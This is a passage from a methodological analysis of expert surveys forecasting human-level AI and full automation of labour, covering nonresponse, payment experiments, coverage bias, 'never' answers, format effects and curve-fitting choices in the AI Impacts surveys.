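The 7.6 percent also describes only the people who replied. Without the same figure for nonrespondents, we can't tell whether enthusiasts were more likely to answer. A low number of enthusiasts also doesn't rule out a shortage of sceptics, because a researcher who thinks HLMI is nonsense and a colleague who has no opinion about it may both have given it very little thought. If only the colleague replies, the survey loses a late forecast and the 7.6 percent hardly changes.

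AI Impacts checked the answers on extinction risk more directly. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of such machines gave a median risk of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. The 2023 paper doesn't break down HLMI dates by how much respondents had thought about these impacts, but the organisers have published the anonymised answers, so others could do that analysis.

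### The $50 experiment

Before the main 2023 survey, the organisers ran a pilot from 11 to 15 October to test whether payment would bring in more replies. They put their 20,066 email addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was generous.

Grace and colleagues say that the paid group in the pilot had "substantially higher response rates", so they offered the $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group. Neither their paper nor the AI Impacts page on the survey gives either group's response rate or compares the groups' forecasts, so it is unclear how much the payment increased participation or whether it changed the forecast dates.

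The missing comparison would have been useful because the groups were random. They began with the same mix of opinions, apart from chance, so a difference between their average forecasts would mostly reflect who had been willing to answer. (Payment might also make people answer more carefully.) If everyone who would answer for nothing would also answer for $50, an analyst could even calculate the average forecast of the people who took part only because of the money:

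m<sub>extra</sub> = (r<sub>paid</sub> × m<sub>paid</sub> − r<sub>unpaid</sub> × m<sub>unpaid</sub>) / (r<sub>paid</sub> − r<sub>unpaid</sub>)

Here r is a group's response rate and m is its average forecast. In an invented example, 20 percent of the paid group replied and gave HLMI an average chance of 50 percent by 2047, while 10 percent of the unpaid group replied and averaged 55 percent. The extra respondents in the paid group must then have averaged 45 percent, ten points below the unpaid respondents. That would suggest, though not prove, that people who refused even the $50 were more sceptical still.

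A pilot of this size could have detected only a large difference. At the invented response rates, about 200 paid and 100 unpaid people would reply, of whom roughly 120 and 60 would give an HLMI forecast. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the gap between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so a real gap of 5 points could go undetected. The organisers also ended the comparison early by offering everyone the money. If they had left the second group unpaid until the survey closed, the reminders would have brought in more replies from both groups.

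Payment can also make a sample larger but less balanced. Fifty dollars is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid company researcher, which might be one reason few industry researchers replied. In some countries, recipients could only direct the money to charity. If that discouraged replies from regions where researchers expect HLMI sooner, the published date would be slightly too late.

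### From two venues to six

The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in the previous year. For 2023, the organisers invited all the authors they could reach from those two conferences and from ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This made the sample nearly four times as large.

Grace and colleagues divided the 2023 respondents by where they had published, to check whether the new venues had caused the 13-year jump in the HLMI date. About 58 percent had published at one of the original conferences. The even-odds date for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year between the original venues and the new ones, so the change of venues explains almost none of the jump. The FAOL dates differed by 6.3 years, still small compared with that forecast's 48-year shift. Grace and colleagues don't report which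 group gave the earlier dates. Most differences for individual tasks were under half a year, although the one for playing all Atari games was 4.5 years.

The result is reassuring about this change, but it provides little evidence about nonresponse. If sceptics ignored the survey equally often at all six venues, respondents from different venues would still give similar answers. The venues are also similar to each other. All six publish peer-reviewed research, and 529 people had published at both an original venue and a new one, so we can't infer from their agreement what researchers who publish at none of them think.

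### Researchers who are not on the list

The 2024 survey's organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. Payments and reminders can't correct this because they only reach people who were invited.

The resulting error in an average doesn't depend on the response rate at all:

coverage bias = share missing from the list × (mean date of those listed − mean date of those missing)

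If a tenth of all experts work at companies that publish nothing and expect a milestone in 2032 on average, while the experts on the survey's invitation list expect it in 2047, the average across all experts is 2045.5. The survey's date will be 1.5 years later than that, even if everyone invited replies. Reweighting the answers may not fix this, because company researchers who publish may have different views from colleagues who work in secret.

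The survey has only a modest coverage problem if it is meant to represent people who publish at six leading venues. In 2023, the organisers found addresses for 92 percent of them, although 8 percent of the emails then bounced. Some of the addresses that bounced may have belonged to academics who had since moved to companies. The gap is wider if readers take the result as the view of AI experts in general, and Portfolio notes that the sample is not representative of the whole AI industry.

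The problem may also be growing. If the leading companies publish less each year, each new survey misses more of their staff. If those people expect HLMI sooner than others do, the surveys would understate how quickly expert opinion is changing, and the real shift between 2023 and 2024 would be larger than the five years they recorded.

There is little direct evidence that company researchers have shorter timelines than academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from universities and others from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. This fits the idea that their timelines are longer, but an academic could expect HLMI by 2035 and still doubt that explosive progress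 would follow. The 25 interviewees were also hand-picked, so they are not a representative sample of either group.

In a blog post on LEAP, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the heads of leading AI companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's experts expect slower progress. But executives have investors to persuade, and their public predictions may differ from what their research staff would write in an anonymous survey.

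Two comparisons point to a smaller difference. Grace and colleagues reported no significant link between working in industry and HLMI forecasts in 2023, but "industry" in their data covers every kind of company, so the average could hide a distinct view at a few leading ones. In LEAP, whose invitees included contributors to leading AI models, industry staff also gave forecasts close to those of the other experts, but only 3.5 percent of the industry staff invited took part.

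## How often experts decline to name a year

Most of the experts missing from a one-time survey never open it. A smaller group takes part but leaves the date question blank or answers it without naming a year. Organisers can count this group, and it was small in the AI Impacts surveys. By contrast, most predictions in books and articles about the future of AI have no date.

### Five ways to avoid a date

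Suppose a survey asks Ines and her colleagues for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving. They could avoid naming a year in at least five ways.

| What the expert does | Example | What an analyst can infer about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the question | An empty box | Nothing |
| Says she doesn't know | "No idea" | Very little |
| Says it won't happen | "Never" | It is later than every year in the survey |
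| Gives a vague range | "Not before 2040" | A limit on at least one side |
| Talks only about capabilities or conditions | "Once AI can run its own experiments" | Nothing, unless she also says when she expects that |

Only some answers that don't name a year are signs of reluctance. An expert who writes "never" has made a bolder forecast than most. An expert who names a condition may have told policymakers something more useful than a year, because they can watch for the condition. A blank answer is the hardest to interpret, since the expert might object to the question, have no opinion or be in a hurry.

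### Missing years in the AI Impacts surveys

The 2023 survey collected 17,793 answers about milestones, each of which should have contained three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues excluded 95 of them because they contained no numeric year. Only respondents given the fixed-probabilities format had to write years, and the organisers split respondents evenly between the formats, so about 8,900 answers called for a year. The excluded answers were 1.1 percent of those, or 0.5 percent of all answers.

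| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone answers | 5,218 | 17,793 |
| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Share of answers that called for years (estimated) | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
| Share of answers that called for probabilities (estimated) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Incomplete | 79 (1.5%) | 568 (3.2%) |

In 2023, respondents were between four and five times as likely to leave out a year as to leave out a probability. Perhaps people find it harder to commit to a year, but the counts are small, and a few people who left out the year on several questions could account for much of the gap.

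Incomplete answers were more common. The 568 incomplete answers in 2023 came from 185 people, about three each. The average respondent faced six or seven milestone questions. Grace and colleagues don't report how many came from each format. If all 568 came from people who had to write years, 7.5 percent of the answers that called for years were unusable. Even then, by the bounds given earlier, the median of all the answers would lie between about the 46th and 54th percentiles of the usable ones.

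Some incomplete answers may still contain a forecast. An expert might write 20 years for a 10 percent chance and 60 years for an even chance, then leave the 90 percent box empty because he doubts that the chance will ever get that high. Excluding his whole answer would discard his late date for an even chance. Another expert might leave the same box empty because he was interrupted.

Excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Respondents most often skipped the fixed-probabilities question about how many years it would take until the job of AI researcher was fully automatable. Only 90.3 percent answered it, so probably about 40 people skipped it. Researchers may dislike putting a date on the end of their own profession, but they may also have been bored after a long run of similar questions about occupations.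 The skip rate for the fixed-years version of the question would help to separate these explanations. It was lower, but Grace and colleagues don't say by how much.

They also don't count "don't know" answers separately. Anyone who typed those words into a year box should be among the 95, so at most about 1 percent of the answers to the year questions can have been "don't know". But a respondent with no idea could also have typed a plausible number to get to the next page, and the organisers couldn't distinguish that from a real forecast.

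The organisers kept some vague answers by editing them, for example by changing "<20" to 20. This saves forecasts they would otherwise lose, but it records the expert's upper limit as the forecast, which is slightly too late.

Few participants therefore openly refused to name a year. Reluctance could still be common among AI researchers in general, because those who dislike naming dates could ignore the invitation.

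### Turning "never" into a number

Grace and colleagues replaced answers of "never" or "infinity" with numbers rather than treating them as missing. They used 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data and the largest number that any other respondent had given in the 2022 data. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages.

Suppose ten experts estimate how many years it will be until HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, and they answer 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 100 and "never". The table shows the result under each rule.

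| Treatment of "never" | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with 100,000,000 years | about 10 million years | 27.5 years |
| Replaced with the largest other answer (100 years) | 40.5 years | 27.5 years |
| Left out | 33.9 years | 25 years |

The first rule makes the mean useless. The second gives a reasonable-looking mean that depends heavily on the most extreme respondent. If the expert who said 100 had said 10,000, the mean would be about 2,020 years. The median is the same under both rules, but leaving the answer out makes the median earlier, as in the hundred-expert panel.

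The AI Impacts headline date comes from averaged probability curves, which respond to extreme dates more like a median does. A respondent whose even-odds date is 10 million or 100 million years away adds almost nothing to the average probability for any year this century. This is probably why Grace and colleagues found that the exact value made no difference to their results.

The rule for placing "never" answers changed between 2022 and 2023, but this can't explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Unless somebody in 2022 wrote a number above 100 million, the 2023 rule places "never" at least as late as the 2022 rule would, so the switch could only have moved the 2023 date later, if it moved it at all.

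A gamma curve always climbs towards 100 percent, so it can't represent an expert who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that HLMI will never arrive. This affects all of these numbers, but it matters little for the date by which HLMI has even odds of arriving and more for claims about when it will be nearly certain.

### How many experts say "never"

Müller and Bostrom asked experts by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. For each probability, respondents could pick a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Of the 170 respondents, two ticked "never" for a 10 percent chance, seven (4.1 percent) for a 50 percent chance and 28 (16.5 percent) for a 90 percent chance. Grace and colleagues don't report how many of their respondents wrote "never".

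The seven respondents who answered "never" for the even-odds date hardly affect its median. If the other 163 all named a year, the median with "never" included is at about the 52nd percentile of the years named. For the 90 percent date, 28 answered "never", which puts the median at about the 60th percentile, so the published median of 2075 is probably too early. At least 21 of those 28 did not answer "never" for the even-odds date, so they apparently thought that HLMI would become more likely than not but never close to certain.

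Another answer in the same survey suggests that some respondents who doubted HLMI would ever arrive did not tick "never". When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8 percent of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". At most seven of them can have ticked "never" when asked when HLMI would have an even chance of existing. The rest presumably named a year, despite having said that no method would contribute to HLMI. Some may have misread the option, but if others meant it, the survey's averages counted their placeholder years as forecasts.

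"Never" was a far more common answer at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where participants voted live on multiple-choice questions. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. One question was when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years", so about four in five gave no latest date. The median answer was "more than 50 years", with or without the people who chose "never".

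It's hard to say why the share was 41 percent in 2006 and 4 percent a few years later. The 2006 question asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder than the later milestone of doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The 2006 voters were also already in the room, so the poll may have included sceptics who would have ignored an emailed survey. The milestone clearly made some difference, because only 14 percent of those who voted on another question that day said we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

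The number of nonanswers in an even older poll is unclear. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take until computers had adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom list the results as percentages, with "more than 50 years" the most common answer at 25 percent, but the figures add up to only 62. If they are percentages, more than a third of the scientists gave no usable answer, but if they are numbers of people, only five did not answer.

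### Published predictions of human-level AI

Writers of books and articles can make predictions about AI without naming a year. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 AI predictions published since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Only 95 (37 percent) gave a date for human-level AI.

The other 162 statements are not refusals to give a date, because nobody had asked for one. Some described scenarios, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI turns out to be cheap to copy. Others described plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. The rest made general claims about the field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

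Analysing only the 95 dated predictions makes the median too early, because it leaves out arguments that AI is impossible, which amount to predicting "never". Armstrong and Sotala don't say how many of the 162 undated entries were of this kind. If there were 20, including them would move the median to about the 61st percentile of the dated predictions. Leaving out the scenarios and plans is less of a problem, since they don't obviously lean towards early or late dates.

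Many of the 95 dated predictions were vague too. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint when the writer had given a range and using his judgment for phrases like "during this century". AI Impacts criticises this method in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version of the collection. The method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" some 50 years apart, though the two writers probably meant much the same thing.

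AI Impacts instead recorded limits from each statement: the latest year in which the writer implied that AI would probably not exist yet, the earliest year in which the writer implied that it probably would, or both. For example, "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first limit, 2080. This method has its own weakness, because a writer who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded under the year 3000.

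AI Impacts also cut the 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person and entries whose collection appeared biased. The median stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's method. Under the new method the two medians were 2033 and 2037, so the way vague statements were read affected the median more than removing a third of the entries did.

The people who volunteer dates may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts (2015) expects early predictions to appear in public more often than late ones, because people with exciting views have more reason to publish them. It notes that an anonymous survey, by contrast, offers little to people who want to be known for a view.

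To estimate the effect, AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey or interview answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. In three sets, the median answers were 7, 11 and 23 years later than in the public statements. In one set the median was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the expected range. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at roughly a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another.

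The true difference may be larger, because the AI@50 poll, one of the three surveys within the expected range, may have a later median than the 2056 that AI Impacts lists. The median voter chose "more than 50 years", so 2056 is a lower limit. However, the comparisons are rough and the groups are small.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that public predictions from before 1980 look unusually optimistic, but the answers to a larger early survey do not. There were only six of these public predictions, all for less than 30 years ahead. Still, the difference suggests that a reader who relied on volunteered dates would have got the wrong impression of what researchers thought at the time.

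### What researchers say about their reluctance

Interviews can reveal why experts leave a survey question blank. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to the interviews mentioned earlier, and 25 (14 percent) agreed. The interviews covered a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems without human help.

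One PhD student said academics who raise such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a leading AI company had the impression, as an outsider, that academics feel unable to discuss the subject for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Company researchers, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged these discussions.

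This is evidence of stigma, but it does not show that anyone refused to give a date. The interviewers' list of questions does not include one asking for a year. Participants could skip questions, and Field and colleagues don't report how many did.

If the stigma does affect surveys, it probably makes the published date too late. An academic who expects HLMI in five years has more to fear from her colleagues than one who expects it in a hundred, so early forecasts would be more likely to go missing. Some of the more sceptical interviewees pointed out that people at the companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they depend on investors. An anonymous survey should weaken both pressures.

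Many interviewees described progress in terms of capabilities. A professor, for instance, said that one milestone would be a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Such answers don't count as avoiding a date, because the interviewers had asked for milestones. Some gave a timeframe without being asked. A PhD student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

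Analysts who dismiss answers that name a capability instead of a year can lose fairly precise forecasts. One company researcher, for example, used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and assumed that this length doubles every four months. He thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. Five doublings would take 20 months, which gives a date of roughly spring 2027, counting from the interviews in August and September 2025.

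There is much less evidence about experts who were asked for a year and declined to give one. Alexander Kruel's interviews produced a median date of 2062 among general AI researchers and 2031 among those who worked on AGI. But the AI Impacts comparison gives only these medians, not the number of interviewees who declined to answer.

Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that he would not answer their questionnaire because he thought it was a waste of time and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all previous work in AI. He let them quote him by name, so he was unlikely to be protecting his reputation. Another expert objected that he could not say what a "typical human" was, a term in their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but Müller and Bostrom persuaded him to answer anyway.

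### Caution or honest uncertainty

Experts may plausibly avoid dates to protect themselves, since a forecast like "in the coming decades" is almost impossible to get wrong, whereas anyone can check a specific year once it has passed. Caution could also affect which year an expert names. One popular theory is that researchers like to say AI is 15 to 25 years away because this is soon enough to make their work sound important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers.

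Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the pattern, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 percent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. But 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent) did too, and most of the non-experts had no career in AI research to protect. A shared habit of thinking about the future in units of about 20 years would explain both figures just as well.

An expert who gives no date may be describing her knowledge accurately. Armstrong and Sotala argue that predicting AI timelines has nearly every feature of tasks at which experts do badly, including that forecasters get almost no feedback and the event has never happened before. They also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can often predict quite well, from progress that needs a new insight. Mathematicians rarely say when someone will solve a famous problem, and few people would fault them for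 it. A researcher who believes that HLMI requires an idea nobody has had yet is in a similar position.

This is a good reason to refuse to name a single year, but a weaker reason to leave the whole question blank. The fixed-probabilities format asks for three numbers of years, so Ines could write 5, 60 and 1,000 to show that she is very unsure. Even an expert who thinks these numbers would be falsely precise usually knows something, and would probably say, for example, that HLMI is unlikely to arrive next month.

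Experts who stay silent because they think a missing insight makes forecasting impossible probably consider HLMI less likely in the next few decades than their colleagues do. Their silence may therefore make the published date too early, whereas academic stigma probably makes it too late.

Organisers could test whether experts leave the year blank to protect their reputations by telling a random half of respondents that their answers will appear under their names. If many more people in that half gave no year, concern for reputation would be part of the reason. Organisers could also ask those who gave no year whether HLMI is more likely to arrive before or after 2050. An expert can answer that without claiming to know the date, and if the survey's median is close to 2050, her answer would show which side of it she is on.

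## Experiments on asking for a year or for a probability

An expert who refuses to name a year for HLMI may still be willing to say how likely it is by 2050. Both questions are about the same belief, but they get different answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast reached 50 percent after 17 years among respondents who gave years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for specified years.

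### The random split between formats

The organisers have used both formats since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* explains that a perfectly consistent forecaster has one curve in mind, which gives the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each year. Asking for the year when the probability reaches 50 percent, or for the probability for a given year, picks out different points on that curve. But the format affected respondents' answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey and in pilot studies. The researchers found no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

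In 2023, Grace and colleagues assigned respondents to the formats at random in equal numbers and kept each person in the same format throughout. Both groups should therefore have contained the same mix of opinions, and any bias in who took the survey should have affected both alike. One group could still have lost more people later, through skipped or unusable answers. But for HLMI, 875 people gave years and 837 gave probabilities, a difference of only 38, which random assignment alone could easily produce. The format itself is almost certainly responsible for the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

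The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and reports the following figures for HLMI.

| Format | Respondents saw | Median answers | Range from the 15th to the 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20, 50 years | 2–20, 7–50, 15–100 years |
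| Fixed-years | 10, 20, 40 years | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0–50%, 4–75%, 10–95% |

The median respondent who named a year gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40.

Earlier surveys found gaps in the same direction. In 2016, people asked for a year gave timelines about 29 percent shorter than people asked for a probability, though the plausible range was 1 to 49 percent. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the difference was 57 percent.

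The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057. Using only one format would have moved that date by seven to ten years, whereas people who refuse the survey on principle were earlier estimated to shift it by roughly two or three. The format also affects comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and would probably have got later dates if they had asked for probabilities.

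Comparisons over time are more reliable, as long as each survey mixes the formats in the same way. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 HLMI answers using only the fixed-probabilities format, after trimming extreme answers. The average date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years earlier in the 2023 survey, almost the same as the 13-year change in the headline result.

### What could cause the gap

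Grace and colleagues did not test any explanation for the gap, but the published answers make some explanations unlikely.

One candidate is anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. Respondents in the fixed-years format saw 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who would otherwise have said 15 years might take the 40 as a hint that later dates are reasonable. (For most other milestones the last year was 50. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept for consistency.)

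Anchoring could explain the HLMI answers, but it doesn't fit the FAOL answers as well. People who named years gave a median of 70 years for a 50 percent chance of FAOL. The fixed-years group saw 10, 20 and 50 years, all earlier than 70, so anchoring should have made their forecasts earlier, but their forecasts were still later. Their median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10 percent, whereas people who named years reached 10 percent after 40. This gap is proportionally smaller than the one for HLMI, where the two groups' dates for 10 percent were 5 and 10 years, so anchoring may have narrowed the gap without reversing it.

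Anchoring could also affect the people who name years. The survey lists the 10 percent chance first, and a respondent who has just typed "5" may not go high enough for the 50 percent chance. This would make dates too early for any milestone, which fits the data better. To test this, the organisers could ask a random half of this group for the 90 percent date first. They could also vary the years in the format that asks for probabilities, for example by showing some people 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 40 and 80.

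Examples in a question can have very large effects on the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers gave examples of unlikely events and asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that researchers have observed this effect only once, and the experiment was about tiny risks rather than dates.

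Rounding is common, but its effect is too small to explain the gap. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public using both formats, and nine of the twelve medians and quartiles for answers given as years fall exactly on a decade, such as 2030 or 2050. Rounding to the nearest decade moves an answer by at most five years, and some people round up while others round down. In the 2023 fixed-years group, linear interpolation between the averages for 10 and 20 years puts the average chance of HLMI within 17 years at roughly 30 percent. Rounding probabilities to the nearest ten points could not raise that to 50 percent.

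Some respondents may also write "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that people answered 50 more often when they could give any number than when they marked an explicit scale from 0 to 100. The AI Impacts surveys use text boxes, so they may well get such answers.

But these answers would not shift the even-odds date by themselves. Suppose a share d of respondents writes 50 percent for every year, and the others have an average forecast of F(t). The reported average is then

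reported average = 0.5 × d + (1 − d) × F(t)

If a fifth of respondents wrote 50 percent for every year, an average of 20 percent among the others would become 26 percent for the whole group, and an average of 80 percent would become 74, but 50 would stay at 50. The curve would be flatter but would still reach 50 percent in the same year.

The date could move later if people answered "50%" mainly for the most distant year, where their real estimate might have been 80%. That would not explain the gap at 20 years, where the average probability was 34.7%. Removing meaningless 50s would lower that average and widen the gap. If a fifth of the answers were meaningless 50s, the rest would average about 31%.

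Another possibility is that asking for a year presupposes that HLMI will arrive. A sceptic who is asked for a probability can easily type a low one, but when asked for a year she has to type a huge number or write "never". Very few people did. The organisers replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years, so one "never" raises the average of 875 answers by more than 100,000 years. The average date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was only 1,310 years away, so apparently nobody answered "never" to that question. The average date for a 90 percent chance was 457,000 years away, which suggests about four "never" answers, or 0.5 percent.

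A larger share of respondents chose "never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which offered a box for it. That survey was also a decade older and used a different definition, so the box may explain only part of the difference. Still, sceptics are probably more likely to answer "never" if the form lists it as an option.

The spread of answers fits this explanation. Optimists gave similar answers in both formats. At the 15th percentile, respondents who named years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI at 7 years, and those who supplied probabilities put it at 10. The difference between formats was much larger among sceptics. About 15 percent of those who supplied probabilities gave HLMI at most a 10 percent chance within 40 years, whereas about 85 percent of those who named years thought it would reach a 10 percent chance within 20.

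If this is the main cause, the fixed-years answers are closer to what respondents believe, and 2047 is too early to represent their views. If anchoring on the offered years matters more, 2047 may be too late. Even if we knew the cause, we wouldn't know which format produces better predictions, since respondents' sincere beliefs can be wrong. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach many narrower milestones within ten years, so researchers could now check which group's answers were more accurate.

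### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The gap between the 2023 dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is even larger and appears in both formats. Among people who named years, the median time until a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was 50 percent for HLMI within 40 years, but only 10 percent for FAOL within 50 years.

The survey also randomly assigned respondents to the HLMI or FAOL question, so differences between the two groups of people cannot explain the gap. But while the experiment on formats changed only the format, the HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their definitions, their stated assumptions and the questions that come before them. Any of these differences could have affected the dates respondents gave.

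The HLMI question's assumption that science continues undisrupted is probably not enough to explain the gap. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave an average chance of 54.6 percent for HLMI within 40 years and 24.7 percent for FAOL within 50. If the assumption were the only difference, respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding a serious disruption at no more than 24.7 / 54.6, or about 45 percent, even if they thought disruption would rule out FAOL entirely. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about science.

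The questions about individual occupations, which came before the FAOL question, are a more promising explanation. When respondents named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, followed by jobs in science. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace AI researchers for 100 years would contradict themselves by predicting full automation in 40.

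But naming a last occupation can't fully explain the late dates, because respondents already gave late dates before naming one. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and the automation of AI researchers in 109. Those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and about 124 years. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including AI research, so these answers contradict each other if we take them literally. People may picture an occupation as more than its tasks, despite the instruction to ignore adoption, or they may think harder about obstacles when considering a specific job.

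Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolating at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because half of all research areas could reach human level long before AI can do everything.

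To find out why the HLMI and FAOL dates differ, organisers could ask some respondents about FAOL without the questions on individual occupations, and add the assumption about science for a random half of them. Until then, a reader who sees only one of the dates is misled. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

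### Pressing an expert who says "I don't know"

Survey organisers have to decide whether to offer a "don't know" option or press for an answer. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments in household surveys that offered a "no opinion" option to some respondents, chosen at random, and not to others. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if the option mainly removed people who had nothing to say. People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education or put little effort into the survey, and more often on questions near the end.

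This suggests that many people who say "don't know" could give a meaningful answer if they tried. It is a stronger reason to press an AI researcher who skips the date because she is tired or in a hurry than one who has thought about HLMI for years and concluded that nobody can predict when it will arrive. The household surveys asked people about their own attitudes, which they could at least examine, but no expert can look up when HLMI will arrive.

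Pressing for a single year can also sacrifice accuracy for precision. Yaniv and Foster studied this trade-off in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). One question concerned how much the US government had spent on education in a certain year. The correct answer was $22.5 billion, but most people preferred the estimate "$18 to $20 billion" to "$20 to $40 billion", even though only the wider range was right. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later found that people's own ranges also contained the truth much less often than they should have.

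An expert who knows that her audience wants precision may say "2045" when "between 2035 and 2100" would describe her view better. If she at first refuses to name a year and the organiser insists, she will probably give a plausible round number, which the organiser then counts the same as a considered forecast. It would be better to press her for a less precise answer, such as an early and a late year, or the chance that HLMI arrives by 2050.

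Organisers could also measure how pressing people to answer changes the result. Suppose they offer a "don't know" option to a random half of respondents. In that half, 80 percent give a forecast, with an average chance of HLMI by 2050 of 50 percent. In the other half, 96 percent give one, and the average is 48 percent. If the option doesn't change anyone else's answer, the same calculation as in the payment example shows that the people who answered only because they lacked the option averaged 38 percent. They are more sceptical than the rest, so a survey that offers the option without adjusting for the missing forecasts would produce a date that is too early.

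### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two formats, analysts need a full curve for each respondent, and AI Impacts uses the gamma curves described earlier. When Ines gives 5, 12 and 30 years for 10, 50 and 90 percent, a computer adjusts the shape and scale of her curve F to make this sum as small as possible:

[F(5) − 0.1]² + [F(12) − 0.5]² + [F(30) − 0.9]²

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. The best fit for Ines gives about 12, 48 and 93 percent in those years, which is close to what she wrote.

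The curves fit other respondents' answers less well. One respondent gave a milestone a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but his fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, overstating his odds by a factor of 777. Adamczewski blames the use of squared differences, which treats a five-point miss near 99 percent as no worse than one near 50 percent. He estimates that more than 15 percent of the fits are extremely poor.

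He then refitted the data with flexible curves that pass through every point. He fitted them with software he developed, but has published the curves so that others can check the analysis. The combined forecast hardly changed, and other standard distributions also made little difference. The misfits seem to matter mostly for individual respondents, and the worst are at the 10 or 90 percent point rather than the 50 percent point.

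The method of averaging has a larger effect, mainly on the early and late parts of the curve. Suppose three experts give HLMI a 5, 10 and 90 percent chance by 2040. The mean is 35 percent and the median is 10. By 2080 they give 20, 90 and 100 percent, so the mean is 70 and the median is 90. The median curve starts lower and ends higher because the median ignores how far the outlying answers are from the middle one. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. For each question, the date at which the curve reached 50 percent was similar under both methods. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference in that date when they tried a mean and a median method on their 2019 data.

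The table shows the combined effect of his choices on the 2023 results.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

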